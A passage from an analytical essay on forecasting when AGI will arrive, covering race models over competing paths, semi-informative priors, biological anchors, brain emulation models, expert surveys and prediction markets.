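| Scaling | 6% | 71% | 12% | 83% |
| New ideas | 2% | 24% | 2% | 14% |
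| Brain emulation | 0.5% | 6% | 0.5% | 3% |
| All paths | 8.5% | median wait 8.2 years | 14.5% | median wait 4.8 years |

(The first set of probabilities adds up to 101% because of rounding.)

Scaling alone would have a median wait of 11.6 years. The other two paths lower the overall median to 8.2 years, although neither is likely to come first. Overlooking a minor path therefore makes the estimated timeline too long.

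Doubling the rate for scaling changes every result in the table. The probabilities that new ideas or brain emulation will arrive first each fall by more than 40%, even though the forecaster has learned nothing discouraging about either, and the median wait falls by more than three years. Optimism about one design therefore shortens the overall timeline and makes the other designs less likely to arrive first. A reader might take "AGI is close", "scaling will get there first" and "emulation is a long shot" for separate findings, when all three follow from one judgement about scaling.

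A constant rate is unrealistic for a path that cannot succeed for a long time. Suppose scaling has a rate of 6% a year, while emulation has no chance for 20 years and a rate of 20% a year after that. Emulation can come first only if scaling fails for the whole 20 years, which has a probability of e^(−1.2), or 30%. If it does, emulation then has a 20/26 chance of coming first, so its overall probability is 0.30 × 0.77, or 23%. Greater optimism about an early path reduces the estimates for late starters the most. If the forecaster doubles the rate for scaling, emulation's probability drops to about 6%.

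The example also shows why a forecaster should give a date with a path's probability. Emulation has a 23% chance of coming first overall, no chance before year 20, and a 77% chance if AGI has not arrived by then.

### Counting years without AGI

The rates so far are invented. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) asked what probability a forecaster with almost no information about AI should give to AGI by the end of 2036. By AGI he meant software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money. He imagined that the forecaster went into isolation in 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched the field, and afterwards heard only how much effort went into AI research and that nobody had yet built AGI.

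The simplest version of Davidson's answer treats each year of research as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. Laplace's rule of succession, a traditional way to estimate such a chance, starts with two imaginary trials, one success and one failure. Applied to AGI, the rule gives a 50% chance of success in the first year of research and 91% within the first ten, which is absurdly high for such an ambitious project. Davidson keeps the imaginary success, which he calls a virtual success, but adds more imaginary failures. If one of N imaginary trials is a success, the chance of success in the first real year is 1/N.

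After m real years without AGI, there has been one success in N + m trials. The next year therefore has a 1/(N + m) chance of success and an (N + m − 1)/(N + m) chance of failure. Each further failure adds one to the top and bottom of the second fraction, so the probability of failing for n more years in a row is

(N + m − 1)/(N + m) × (N + m)/(N + m + 1) × … × (N + m + n − 2)/(N + m + n − 1).

Each denominator cancels the numerator after it, which leaves (N + m − 1)/(N + m + n − 1). AGI arrives within the n years unless all of them fail, so

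P(AGI within n years) = 1 − (N + m − 1)/(N + m + n − 1) = n/(N + m + n − 1).

Davidson's central choice for N is 300. By the end of 2020, 64 years of research had not produced AGI, and 16 years remained until the end of 2036. The formula gives 16/(300 + 64 + 16 − 1) = 16/379, or 4.2%. Laplace's rule corresponds to N = 2 and gives 16/81, or about 20%. Davidson chose N by comparing AGI with other ambitious technologies, a choice of reference class that he called highly subjective. He favoured values between 100 and 1,000, which give probabilities from 8.9% down to 1.5%.

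Counting calendar years ignores how much the field has grown. Davidson therefore repeated the calculation with other kinds of trial, such as a 1% increase in the total years researchers have spent on AI. His central estimate for 2036 rose to 8%, and to 15% when he counted increases in the computing used to develop the largest systems. After combining these versions and giving a 10% weight to the possibility that AGI is impossible, he settled on about 8%, with a plausible range from 1% to 18%.

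The formula does not account for what AI systems can do. With N at 300, the chance of success in the next year was 1/364 at the end of 2020 and will be 1/370 at the end of 2026. It has hardly changed during six years in which language models went from writing passable paragraphs to completing hours of programming work. Davidson lists this among the weaknesses of his framework, and notes that some people think the most important evidence available is about how close AGI is. He meant his result as a starting point for forecasters to revise.

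The formula also does not distinguish between paths. A year without AGI counts as one failure whether researchers spent it writing symbolic rules or training networks. A forecaster could give each path its own N, but would then again have to decide how to divide the list. Five paths with a first-year chance of 1/300 each give AGI a first-year chance of about 1/60, so splitting one path into five makes AGI look closer.

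A better use of the formula is to check the total. The invented rates in the first table add up to 8.5% a year, about 30 times the 0.27% that Davidson's central settings implied for 2021. Many forecasters would defend the higher figure, but they should be able to cite evidence that justifies a thirtyfold increase.

### Biological anchors

In her 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors*, Cotra built an arrival curve for one path, large trained networks. She forecast when AI would arrive that could change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Scott Alexander, who summarised the method in *Biological Anchors* (2022), thought such AI would probably have to be about as smart as humans. Cotra estimated how much computing it would take to train such AI, then how soon a developer could afford that much, allowing for cheaper chips, bigger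 budgets and better algorithms.

Nobody knew how much computing the training would take, so Cotra used several guesses based on biology and gave each a weight.

| Hypothesis about the training requirement | Weight |
|---|---|
| Brain-sized network, with feedback on its actions within seconds or minutes (short horizon) | 20% |
| Brain-sized network, with feedback after an intermediate delay (medium horizon) | 30% |
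| Brain-sized network, with feedback after as long as years (long horizon) | 15% |
| As much computing as a human brain does while growing up | 5% |
| Network with about as many adjustable weights as the human genome has units of information | 10% |
| As much computing as all animal brains did during evolution | 10% |
| None of these | 10% |

The typical requirement is about 10²⁸ arithmetic operations under the childhood hypothesis, 10³² under the short horizon and 10³⁷ under the long one. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³.

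Cotra combined the hypotheses as a weighted mixture:

F(t) = Σ w_k F_k(t).

Here F(t) is the probability that developers can afford the training by year t, w_k is the weight of hypothesis k, F_k(t) is the same probability if hypothesis k is correct, and Σ sums over all the hypotheses.

A mixture of rival hypotheses is easy to confuse with a race between independent paths. Suppose two hypotheses, only one of which can be correct, have equal weight and give AGI by 2040 a probability of 80% and 20%. The mixture gives the average, 50%. If the same figures belonged to independent paths, either of which could produce AGI, the probability would be 1 − (0.2 × 0.8), or 84%. Cotra's hypotheses form a mixture because they are rival guesses about what one path requires. The evolution hypothesis, for example, uses natural selection to estimate how much computing a network might need, and does not assume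 that anyone will evolve programs.

According to Sarma and colleagues, the original report put the median at about 2050, and Cotra moved her own median to about 2040 in 2022. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander writes that Davidson's 2023 version of the model, in which AI speeds up AI research, moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

Alexander also describes a 2025 review in which John Crox compared the forecasts with data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. Crox found that Cotra and Davidson had been nearly right about spending and chip prices but badly wrong about algorithms. They had expected better algorithms to make training about 30% more efficient each year, but the actual figure was about 200%. Because of this and some smaller errors, they expected effective computing (the amount of computing adjusted for how efficiently algorithms use it) to grow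 by a factor of 3.6 a year, when it actually grew by a factor of 10.7.

Alexander describes the gap in the model as a factor of about 10¹². By a rough calculation, effective computing takes about 22 years to grow that much at 3.6 times a year, and about 12 years at 10.7 times a year. Correcting only the figure for algorithms gives about 13 years, so that figure accounts for most of the error. When Crox put Epoch's figures into Davidson's full model, it gave a date of 2030.

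Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on one study, by Hernandez and Brown. They found that the computing needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network, had halved about every 16 months, an efficiency gain of roughly 68% a year. Cotra suspected that progress towards transformative AI would be slower than progress on a narrow test, so she adjusted the figure down. Later research found that the measured speed of progress varies about tenfold between easy and hard tasks, and Alexander argues that matching AlexNet was an easy task. Cotra warned readers that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model.

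The date of 2030 is closer to current opinion than the original forecast was, but this does not confirm it. Nobody has built the system that the model describes, so nobody knows whether the biological guesses were good. The new date also depends on very fast growth continuing, and developers cannot multiply their spending every year indefinitely. Epoch's own model derives the training requirement from scaling laws instead of biology. Sarma and colleagues report that in March 2026 its median was around 2033. The two models agree partly because both extrapolate the same growth in computing.

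Holden Karnofsky defended a more modest use of the method in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, though he agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard. But even the bounds can be too narrow. Alexander notes that Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance to timelines as short as today's median. He quotes Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, who objected that the model used single values for important quantities such as algorithmic progress. A range would have spread the forecast over more years.

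Yudkowsky used the logic of the race formula to object to Cotra's model. He argued that its date assumed large networks would be the path, but that if they were going to take until the 2050s, researchers would probably discover another path before then. In the formula's terms, Cotra had calculated a curve for one path, and the first arrival among all paths can't be later than the arrival on that one. Alexander judges that Yudkowsky was right to expect AGI before 2050, although no new path has overtaken large networks, which have advanced faster than Cotra forecast.

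### Where the 2064 date for brain emulation comes from

Brain emulation needs its own arrival curve. Sarma and colleagues report a 50% probability of emulation by 2064 and credit the figure to a technical roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008). But the same date is the main result of a later paper, Sandberg's *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014), which gives a 50% chance of emulation before 2064, "if it ever arrives".

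The paper's revision history is also evidence against a 2008 origin for the 2064 date. The first two versions used different data on computing costs, which gives a median of 2059, the date Hanson quoted in a blog post, *Computing Cost Floor Soon*. The 2064 date appeared when Sandberg switched to other data for version 1.2. By the time it reached the RAND review, the date seems to have been attributed to the wrong source and its condition omitted.

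In Sandberg's model, emulation arrives once there is enough affordable computing, a way to scan a whole brain, and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a working program. The model uses the Monte Carlo method, which repeatedly draws random values for everything uncertain and calculates the result. Sandberg ran 100,000 scenarios. In each, the program drew the level of detail an emulation needs, a hardware budget between $1 million and $1 billion, a future curve for computing costs, and a date within the next 30 years for the start of serious scanning research. It then drew the time needed for scanning (typically about a decade) and for the neuroscience, which Sandberg considered the hardest part to estimate.

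The results depend heavily on the curve for computing costs. Sandberg's main version uses an S-shaped curve, where computing power per dollar eventually stops rising. In some runs it stops rising before anyone can afford an emulation.

| Cost data and type of curve | Runs that never reach emulation | Median, if emulation arrives | Probability of emulation by that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer data, S-shaped | 20% | 2064 | 40% |
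| Older data, S-shaped | 51% | 2059 | about 25% |
| Newer data, steady exponential growth | 0% | 2115 | 50% |

The last column follows from the two before it. If 20% of runs never reach emulation, the probability of emulation by 2064 is half of 80%, or 40%. The overall probability reaches 50% only in the early 2070s. With the older data, the conditional median is five years earlier, but the overall probability never reaches 50%. A reader who saw only the medians would think the older data were more favourable to emulation.

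Hanson thought it implausible that computing costs would soon stop falling permanently while still far above the cost of running a biological brain. He also objected that the money available for a project never grows in the model. Removing the limit on how far costs can fall answers the first objection, and every run then eventually reaches emulation. But the exponential curve follows the slower long-term trend in computing rather than the faster growth after 2000, so the median arrival date moves half a century later. Hanson's argument therefore supports a higher chance that emulation will arrive someday, but not an earlier date.

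All the versions assume that brains can be emulated and that researchers can learn to interpret the scans. Sandberg did not try to estimate the probability that these assumptions hold, and he described his inputs as largely his own guesses. Hardware was the last requirement to arrive in 56% of his main runs, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. In their review, by contrast, Ruohan Zhang and colleagues consider the difficulty of measuring a living brain the main obstacle. If they are right, a curve that depends mostly on computing costs is a poor guide to the date.

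A forecaster who has a curve for each of two paths can apply the race formula as a sum over periods. Sandberg's main runs divide into five equal groups, in which emulation arrives before 2053, from 2053 to 2064, from 2064 to 2080, after 2080, or never. The forecaster then needs the probability that large networks have still not produced AGI when emulation arrives. The next table uses invented figures for this probability. The slow curve has a median near 2050, like Cotra's in 2020, and the fast curve has a median near 2030.

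| When emulation arrives | Probability | Networks still unfinished (slow curve) | Networks still unfinished (fast curve) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2053 | 20% | 50% | 20% |
| 2053 to 2064 | 20% | 40% | 15% |
| 2064 to 2080 | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| After 2080 | 20% | 20% | 5% |
| Never | 20% | – | – |
| **Emulation arrives first** | | **28%** | **10%** |

Multiplying across each row and adding the results gives emulation a 28% chance of coming first against the slow curve and 10% against the fast one. The assumptions about brains are the same in both cases, so a correction like Crox's to the estimated speed of progress in network algorithms is enough to remove nearly two thirds of emulation's chance.

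### Several paths in one model

*Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) describes the project as an attempt to map the main hypotheses and disagreements in debates about catastrophic risks from AI. The project put several paths to advanced AI into the same piece of software. The part about paths forecasts "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do, or quickly learn to do, almost all the economically relevant information-processing work that people do.

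The model has separate entries for current deep learning, hybrids, evolutionary search, brain emulation, designs that borrow from cognitive science or neuroscience, and all other paths combined. Each path arrives once its hardware and software are both ready, and the earliest arrival date is the model's estimate for advanced AI.

The model uses one set of assumptions about chip prices and project budgets to estimate the hardware available to every path. The paths need different amounts of hardware, which the modellers estimate from four of Cotra's biological anchors, slightly modified, and one of their own. If computing becomes cheap sooner than expected, several paths benefit at once. The software requirements differ more. For evolutionary search, for example, the modellers consider whether environments that reward general intelligence are rare, and whether an evolving system would need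 a body.

The modellers point out two errors that such a structure can produce. The first is that taking the earliest of several uncertain dates makes AGI look too close. Suppose that three paths would all arrive in 2050, and that each estimate is independently equally likely to be ten years too early or ten years too late. The earliest estimate will be 2040 unless all three are too late, so it will be 2040 in seven cases out of eight. The second error occurs within a path and has the opposite effect. A path must wait for its last requirement, and the latest of several uncertain dates tends to be too late. The modellers did not know which error was larger, so they corrected neither.

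The final date is a weighted average of the race's result and those of other methods, such as comparisons with past technologies and extrapolation of AI progress. The software's calculations run in one direction only, so it has no good way to represent feedback, such as a partly successful path speeding up another path or attracting more money.

### When paths affect each other

Real paths share chips, money, researchers and ideas, so the race formula's assumption that they are independent is false. A simple fix is to calculate each path's chance of arriving first separately in different possible worlds, then average the results. For example, AI progress might be equally likely to be fast, which doubles the three rates in the first table, or slow, which halves them. Scaling would still have a 71% chance of coming first, because its share of the total rate is the same in both worlds.

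However, the probability of waiting more than 30 years for AGI rises from about 8% with the original rates to about 14% when averaged over the two worlds. The paths now tend to fail together, so having several gives less protection against a long delay.

Evidence about one path is also evidence about the others. If ten years pass without AGI, the probability of the fast world falls from 50% to 22%, and the forecaster has to lower the estimated rate for every path. In an independent race, ten years without success would not have changed the forecaster's estimate of any rate.

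Cheaper chips, general enthusiasm for AI, and shared ideas help most paths. For example, Zanichelli and colleagues include modern machine learning, along with better microscopes, among the developments that have transformed brain emulation since the 2008 roadmap. Progress on neural networks has therefore helped emulation somewhat, even while making it less likely to come first.

Money can link the paths in the opposite direction. Success in scaling attracts researchers and funding that might have gone to a much smaller field such as emulation. If scaling stalled, some of that money could go to new ideas, raising their rate as the rate for scaling fell. Investors might instead abandon AI altogether. Sarma and colleagues think it plausible that there will be another "AI winter", a period of reduced funding and slow progress like those of past decades. To estimate how a failure of scaling would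 affect the other paths, a forecaster has to judge which reaction is more likely.

### Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

The most important link between paths may be AI that does research. If AI research assistants tripled all the rates in the first table five years from now, the median wait for AGI would fall from 8.2 years to 6.1, but each path's chance of arriving first would stay the same. Davidson's 2023 version of Cotra's model included this kind of feedback, which is why its median was ten years earlier than hers.

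There is good evidence that AI already helps to build AI. Sarma and colleagues cite a January 2026 report by Helen Toner and colleagues on a workshop about automating AI research. The workshop's participants broadly agreed that leading AI companies were using their own systems to speed up research and development, with each generation of models helping to build the next. They disagreed sharply about how far this could go and whether it might lead to a rapid acceleration that people would struggle to control.

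Several forecasters have also shortened their timelines for automated research. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* raises its estimate of the probability that AI research and development will be fully automated by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a little under 30%. Cotra, who now works at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that her forecasts of software engineering ability from that January already seemed much too conservative.

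These revisions respond to real surprises, but they are forecasts that nobody has yet checked against an automated laboratory. They are also unstable. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) moved the other way, judging full automation within three years to be about half as likely as before. Not all the forecasts are independent, either. A METR researcher's February 2026 model of research automation is a simplified version of the AI Futures Project's model, so agreement between the two adds little evidence.

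Direct measurement has become harder because many developers now use AI agents on several tasks at once, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). The usual study compares how long a task takes with and without AI, which is misleading when a developer does other work in the meantime. METR has been looking at alternatives, such as automated analysis of the records coding agents leave behind.

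Even an accurate measurement of coding speed would not settle the question, because research involves more than coding. Suppose that programming takes 40% of a research team's time and AI makes it ten times faster. Work that took 100 days now takes 64, with four for programming and 60 for everything else, so the team is only about 1.6 times faster. The gain is even smaller if the team must also wait for scarce chips to run its experiments. Sarma and colleagues therefore recommend tracking the overall pace of AI progress as well as the share of code that AI writes.

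The evidence for acceleration in the overall pace is weaker. Alexander wrote in February 2026 that AI's improvement of itself had "barely begun to have effects", and he attributed the speed of recent progress to growth in computing and better algorithms. AI could be partly responsible for the better algorithms, but the estimate of 200% a year comes from data for 2020 to 2025, mostly before coding agents were any good. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) is similarly cautious, listing "AI starts to build itself… maybe" among its evidence. A reasonable forecaster in 2026 should include some acceleration in the model but give a wide range for its size.

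The acceleration may also help some paths much more than others. Redwood Research expects the fastest progress on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. Much of the engineering behind scaling is like this, since it is easy to measure whether a program runs faster. The search for a missing idea fits the description less well, and emulation still requires people to prepare brain tissue, run microscopes and record from living animals. If AI triples the rates for scaling and new ideas after five years but does nothing for emulation, the chance that emulation comes first falls from 5.9% to 3.4%.

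## What surveys, panels and forecasting platforms say about the paths

The race formula requires a probability for each path in each year. A forecaster who has no model of a path could use experts' estimates, but the surveys that mention paths have mostly asked researchers which methods might help, or whether one method would be enough, rather than how likely each path is to arrive first.

### A checklist of methods

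*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) reports a survey that Müller and Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013. They invited 549 people and received 170 responses. The invitees were participants in one conference on the philosophy and theory of AI and two on AGI, members of a Greek association of AI researchers, and 100 of the field's most-cited authors.

Their first question was which research approaches "might contribute the most" to machines that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Respondents could tick any number of 17 options, including these eleven.

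| Option | Share of respondents who ticked it |
|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 47.9% |
| Integrated cognitive architectures (designs that join memory, perception and reasoning in one system) | 42.0% |
| Algorithms drawn from computational neuroscience | 42.0% |
| Neural networks | 39.6% |
| Faster hardware | 37.3% |
| Large datasets | 35.5% |
| Methods that nobody yet knows | 32.5% |
| Whole brain emulation | 29.0% |
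| Evolutionary methods | 29.0% |
| Logic-based systems | 21.3% |
| No method will ever contribute | 17.8% |

The figures for all 17 options add up to about 474%, so the average respondent ticked between four and five boxes. Two in five thought that neural networks might be among the main contributors, but this doesn't mean networks had a 40% chance of reaching advanced AI first. Someone nearly certain of networks would have ticked the same box as someone who thought them one useful ingredient among six. Likewise, the 32.5% for unknown methods shows that about a third of respondents took them seriously when the list offered them, not that an unknown method had a 32.5% chance of reaching advanced AI first.

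The list also splits up scaling, which is now the leading path. Scaling needs neural networks, faster hardware and large datasets together, but each had its own box. Given the published totals, 35% of respondents could have ticked all three, or none could have, so the survey cannot show how much support scaling had in 2013.

Some answers are hard to reconcile. About 30 people ticked "no method will ever contribute", but only two ticked "never" when asked by what year such machines would have a 10% chance of existing. Perhaps some of the 30 meant that no single method would be enough. Müller and Bostrom included the question partly to make respondents think about what was involved before they gave dates, and wrote that "the particular options are not of much significance".

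The four groups gave similar answers except on brain emulation, which was ticked by 46% of the AGI-conference group and none of the most-cited researchers. Only 29 of the most-cited researchers replied, but the small sample is unlikely to explain the zero. If 10% of such researchers favoured emulation, a random sample of 29 would include no supporters only about 5% of the time (0.9²⁹). The AGI group supplied 72 of the 170 responses, so the overall figure of 29% for emulation depends heavily on whom Müller and Bostrom invited and who replied.

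The AGI group also gave earlier dates, with a median of 2040 for a 50% chance, compared with 2050 for the most-cited researchers. But Müller and Bostrom found no relevant correlation between the approaches people ticked and the dates they gave. They had wondered, for example, whether people who thought intelligence requires a body would expect a longer wait. This is evidence against the idea that people who favour a path expect AGI sooner, but it is mild because ticking a box is a weak sign of attachment.

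### Whether scaling will be enough

AAAI, a scientific society for AI researchers, asked about scaling more directly in its survey on the future of AI research (AAAI, 2025). Of the 475 respondents, 67% worked mainly in universities and 19% in corporate research. About a fifth were students. Among those who answered the question on AGI, 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed. Respondents chose which themes to answer questions about (slightly over 55% chose reasoning, and 31% chose AI with a physical body), so the 76% is not a share of all 475.

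The result is strong evidence of doubt about scaling, but "unlikely" covers a wide range of probabilities. A researcher might give scaling 35%, new ideas 25%, hybrids 15%, all other paths 10%, and no AGI at all 15%. This researcher would call scaling unlikely to succeed and still rate it the most probable path. If most of the 76% think this way, they disagree with the scaling camp much less than you would infer from the headline figure, though they disagree a great deal if they give scaling only 5%.

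The Decoder changed the claim slightly in its headline, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. The survey question was about scaling up current approaches. A respondent could doubt that scaling would be enough and still expect the first AGI to be a language model with something new added.

AAAI's respondents also estimated the minimum percentage of symbolic AI techniques that human-level reasoning would require. Of those who answered, 61.8% said at least half, including 24.8% who said three quarters or more. These figures are weaker evidence of support for hybrids than they appear, because the percentage might refer to a program's code, its computing time or the share of problems that its rules solve. The remaining 38.2% chose 25% or less, so the form seems to have had no option between a quarter and a half, and anyone who thought a third was right had to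 choose a higher or lower figure. Evolution had less support. Of those who answered the questions on AI with a physical body, 35% agreed that artificial evolution was a promising route to it.

AAAI's panel worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025, before GPT-5 and before coding agents did hours of work at a time. A new survey could show less doubt about scaling, or the same amount if respondents doubt it because of abilities that newer systems still lack.

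### Ratings of three paradigms

For *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Kilian, Ventura and Bailey asked 79 people to rate three options. They approached AI researchers, risk analysts, and people on AI safety forums and at conferences. Respondents rated their own knowledge at levels from basic to expert. The option labelled "hybrid" in the published results seems to be the one defined as "current paradigm plus" in the questionnaire.

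| Option | What it means | Average likelihood rating |
|---|---|---|
| Current paradigm | Present machine learning methods scale up to AGI | 0.50 |
| Current paradigm plus | Present methods are on the right track but need additional techniques | 0.72 |
| New paradigm | Advanced AI requires an entirely new approach | 0.60 |

The ratings add up to 1.82. Kilian and colleagues told respondents to judge each option independently, and some respondents complained that the options in several questions overlapped. But overlap cannot be the whole explanation, because the ratings for dates add up to 1.51 even though the periods don't overlap. Respondents gave 0.42 to advanced AI within 20 years, 0.66 to 20 to 40 years, and 0.43 to more than 40 years. These ratings are plausibility scores, although Kilian and colleagues sometimes write them as percentages.

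On average, respondents found it most plausible that present methods would need substantial additions. The order of the ratings is safer to use than percentages calculated from them. Dividing each paradigm's rating by the total gives 27% for the current paradigm, 40% for the current paradigm plus, and 33% for a new one. These figures can be read as probabilities only if the options do not overlap and someone who rates one option at 0.6 and another at 0.3 thinks the first is twice as probable.

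Even the order is out of date, because the boundary between the options has moved. The questionnaire's definitions gave slow, deliberate reasoning as an example of what a new paradigm might bring. Companies have since trained language models to reason step by step, and most people would now call those models part of the current paradigm. A respondent who chose "new paradigm" in 2022 could therefore have had in mind the same kind of system as one who chooses "current paradigm" in 2026.

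A smaller group of 42 also rated how strongly each option would affect security and stability. They gave the current paradigm 0.76, the plus version 0.42 and a new paradigm 0.34. The current paradigm was therefore rated highest for impact but lowest for likelihood. One would expect this result if people discounted the outcome they feared most, but also if they had sound technical doubts about present methods. Group averages cannot separate the two explanations.

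### Direct questions about the path

Forecasting platforms have a few questions about which method will produce the first AGI, though these seem to be much rarer than questions about dates. One of the clearest is *Will the first AGI be based on deep learning?*, which Barnett posed on Metaculus, a website where forecasters earn points for accuracy. In October 2024 the median answer from 267 forecasters was 95% and the mean was 84.8%, so a minority must have given much lower figures.

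Manifold, a play-money prediction market, hosted a narrower question, *Will the first artificial superintelligence (ASI) be a large language model (LLM)?* Superintelligence usually means AI that far surpasses people in almost every field. In December 2025, the market price implied a 39% chance of yes.

The two figures are compatible. The essay *New Paradigms Won't Save You* points out that the first AGI could use deep learning without being a language model, and that LeCun expects something like this. An AGI that used his JEPA design would count as a "yes" on Metaculus even though it wouldn't be a language model. Dividing 39 by 95 would not give language models' share of deep learning's chance, because the questions concern different milestones and different people answered them more than a year apart. One Manifold commenter argued that AGI, not people, would build the first superintelligence,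 in which case the superintelligence's design could differ from the first AGI's.

The 95% figure also cannot help anyone choose between scaling, most proposals for new ideas, and most hybrids, because "deep learning" covers all of them. It mainly implies that the typical forecaster left about 5% for brain emulation, purely symbolic AI and every method nobody has named. Given how little probability people in the fault-tree experiment moved into "all other problems", 5% may be too low.

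### The latest dates

Far more people forecast dates than paths. The Forecasting Research Institute's *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, technologists and the public about AI's future capabilities, adoption and effects. The institute also puts some questions to superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The next table compares the institute's figures from April and May 2026 with those on Metaculus's July 2026 question list and those from a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts. The institute published its figures in June 2026 in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, and Katja Grace and colleagues reported the AI Impacts survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024).

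| Who answered | Event | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2116 |
| Institute's experts, 2026 | Most panel members agree that AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Institute's superforecasters, 2026 | Most panel members agree that AGI exists | 2047, if before 2100 |
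| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | General AI | October 2032 |

Much of the spread comes from definitions. The institute requires AI to outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Alexander writes in *Through a Glass Darkly* that the easier Metaculus question requires AI to pass a university entrance exam, interpret ambiguous sentences, play video games and pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell the machine from a person. The harder one adds expert-level questions, programming interviews and assembling a Lego set. These standards are lower than "every task".

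The institute's dates are conditional, as is Sandberg's 2064 for brain emulation. They apply only if most panel members agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The experts gave that a median probability of 80%, so their overall probability for 2050 is roughly 40% rather than 50%.

The institute's first report of an earlier result from the same panel didn't match the question it had asked. It had described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030, and asked what percentage of panel members would choose each as the best match at the end of that year. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the institute reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) objected that the two are different. A forecaster who was certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" would answer 23%,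 even though they saw almost no chance of a majority choosing it. Another forecaster could give the same answer because they saw a 23% chance that everyone would choose it. The institute has since changed its report to match the question.

### "Every task" and "every occupation"

The 69-year gap in the AI Impacts survey comes from two questions that should have nearly the same answer. Alexander quotes the wording from Grace's 2016 survey. The first question was when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The second was when "machines could be built" to do the work of any occupation better and at lower cost than people. Machines that can do every task can do the tasks in every occupation, so the second date should be no later than the first.

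In three surveys, respondents gave much later dates for the automation of all occupations than for all tasks. The medians for tasks and occupations were 2061 and 2138 in 2016, 2060 and 2164 in 2022, and 2047 and 2116 in 2023. Sarma and colleagues at RAND say the dates for occupations are later because full automation of labour requires economic deployment as well as capability. But the question's phrase "could be built" refers to what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it. Respondents may have read the question as the RAND researchers did, and added decades for laws, customers and unions.

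The order of the questions may have contributed. In 2016, respondents estimated dates for several particular occupations before they were asked about all occupations. Someone who has just thought about what a surgeon does will find it easier to imagine an occupation that is hard to automate. The phrase "every task" covers the same difficulties but doesn't bring any of them to mind. Support theory predicts this kind of effect.

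Alexander suggests a simpler explanation, that most respondents had no settled opinion and made one up on the spot. Many of them built vision programs or robot arms and might never have considered the question. The 2022 survey supports him. It included several milestones that AI had already reached, such as playing poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker. The judges considered that a program called Pluribus had reached that level in 2019, but the median forecast was 2027.

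The wording of a question can change forecasts even when the event stays the same. In 2016, some researchers were asked for the year by which AI would have a 50% chance of being able to sort unfamiliar objects into classes, and they chose about 2020. Others were asked for the probability that AI could do this by 2026, and they also said 50%. Sarma and colleagues estimate that such effects usually shift AGI dates by 10 to 15 years.

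A shift of 69 years would also change the probabilities of the paths. In Sandberg's main model, most arrivals of brain emulation come after 2053. A researcher who expects machines to match people around 2047 can therefore consider emulation unlikely to come first. If the same researcher took 2116 seriously, emulation would have several more decades to come first. The surveys did not ask for a path and a date together, so respondents did not have to consider this connection.

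### What prediction markets add

Unlike survey respondents, traders in a prediction market can lose money by being careless. They buy and sell shares that pay a fixed amount, say $1, if an event happens. If a "yes" share costs 40 cents, anyone who thinks the event is 60% likely expects to profit by buying, and such purchases push the price up. People who are confident enough to stake money therefore have more influence on the price, which can change within minutes of new evidence.

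Metaculus uses points instead of shares, and its main forecast gives more weight to people with good records. Alexander reports that Vasco Grilo compared 1,373 of its resolved yes-or-no forecasts with Laplace's rule of succession. The Metaculus forecasts scored better by an average of 1.25 points overall and 0.88 points on the 56 questions about AI. But most Metaculus questions resolve within about a year, so this record is weak evidence of how accurate forecasts for 2050 will be.

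Markets work less well over long periods, because a trader's money earns nothing while it is tied up in a bet. Suppose a "yes" share in AGI by 2040 costs 50 cents in 2026 and a safe investment pays 4% a year. In 14 years the 50 cents would grow to 87 cents in the safe investment. Buying "yes" is therefore better only for someone who thinks AGI by 2040 is at least 87% likely, or buying "no" at the same price for someone who thinks it is at most 13% likely. Everyone in between does better with the safe investment, even if they are sure the market price is wrong. If the share paid out in one year, that range would be only 48% to 52%.

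A platform can remove much of this problem by paying interest on stakes. Traders can also sell before the market resolves, but their profit then depends on what other traders believe, not on whether AGI has arrived.

AGI raises a further difficulty, since its arrival could change what money is worth. If a dollar is worth v times as much to a trader in a world with AGI as in a world without it, and the trader gives AGI a probability p, the fair price of a "yes" share (ignoring interest) is

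price = pv / (pv + 1 − p).

With p at 60% and v at one half, the fair price is 43 cents. A reader who treated that price as a probability would underestimate p by 17 percentage points. If traders expected to need money more after AGI, perhaps because they had lost their jobs, the price would be higher than p instead.

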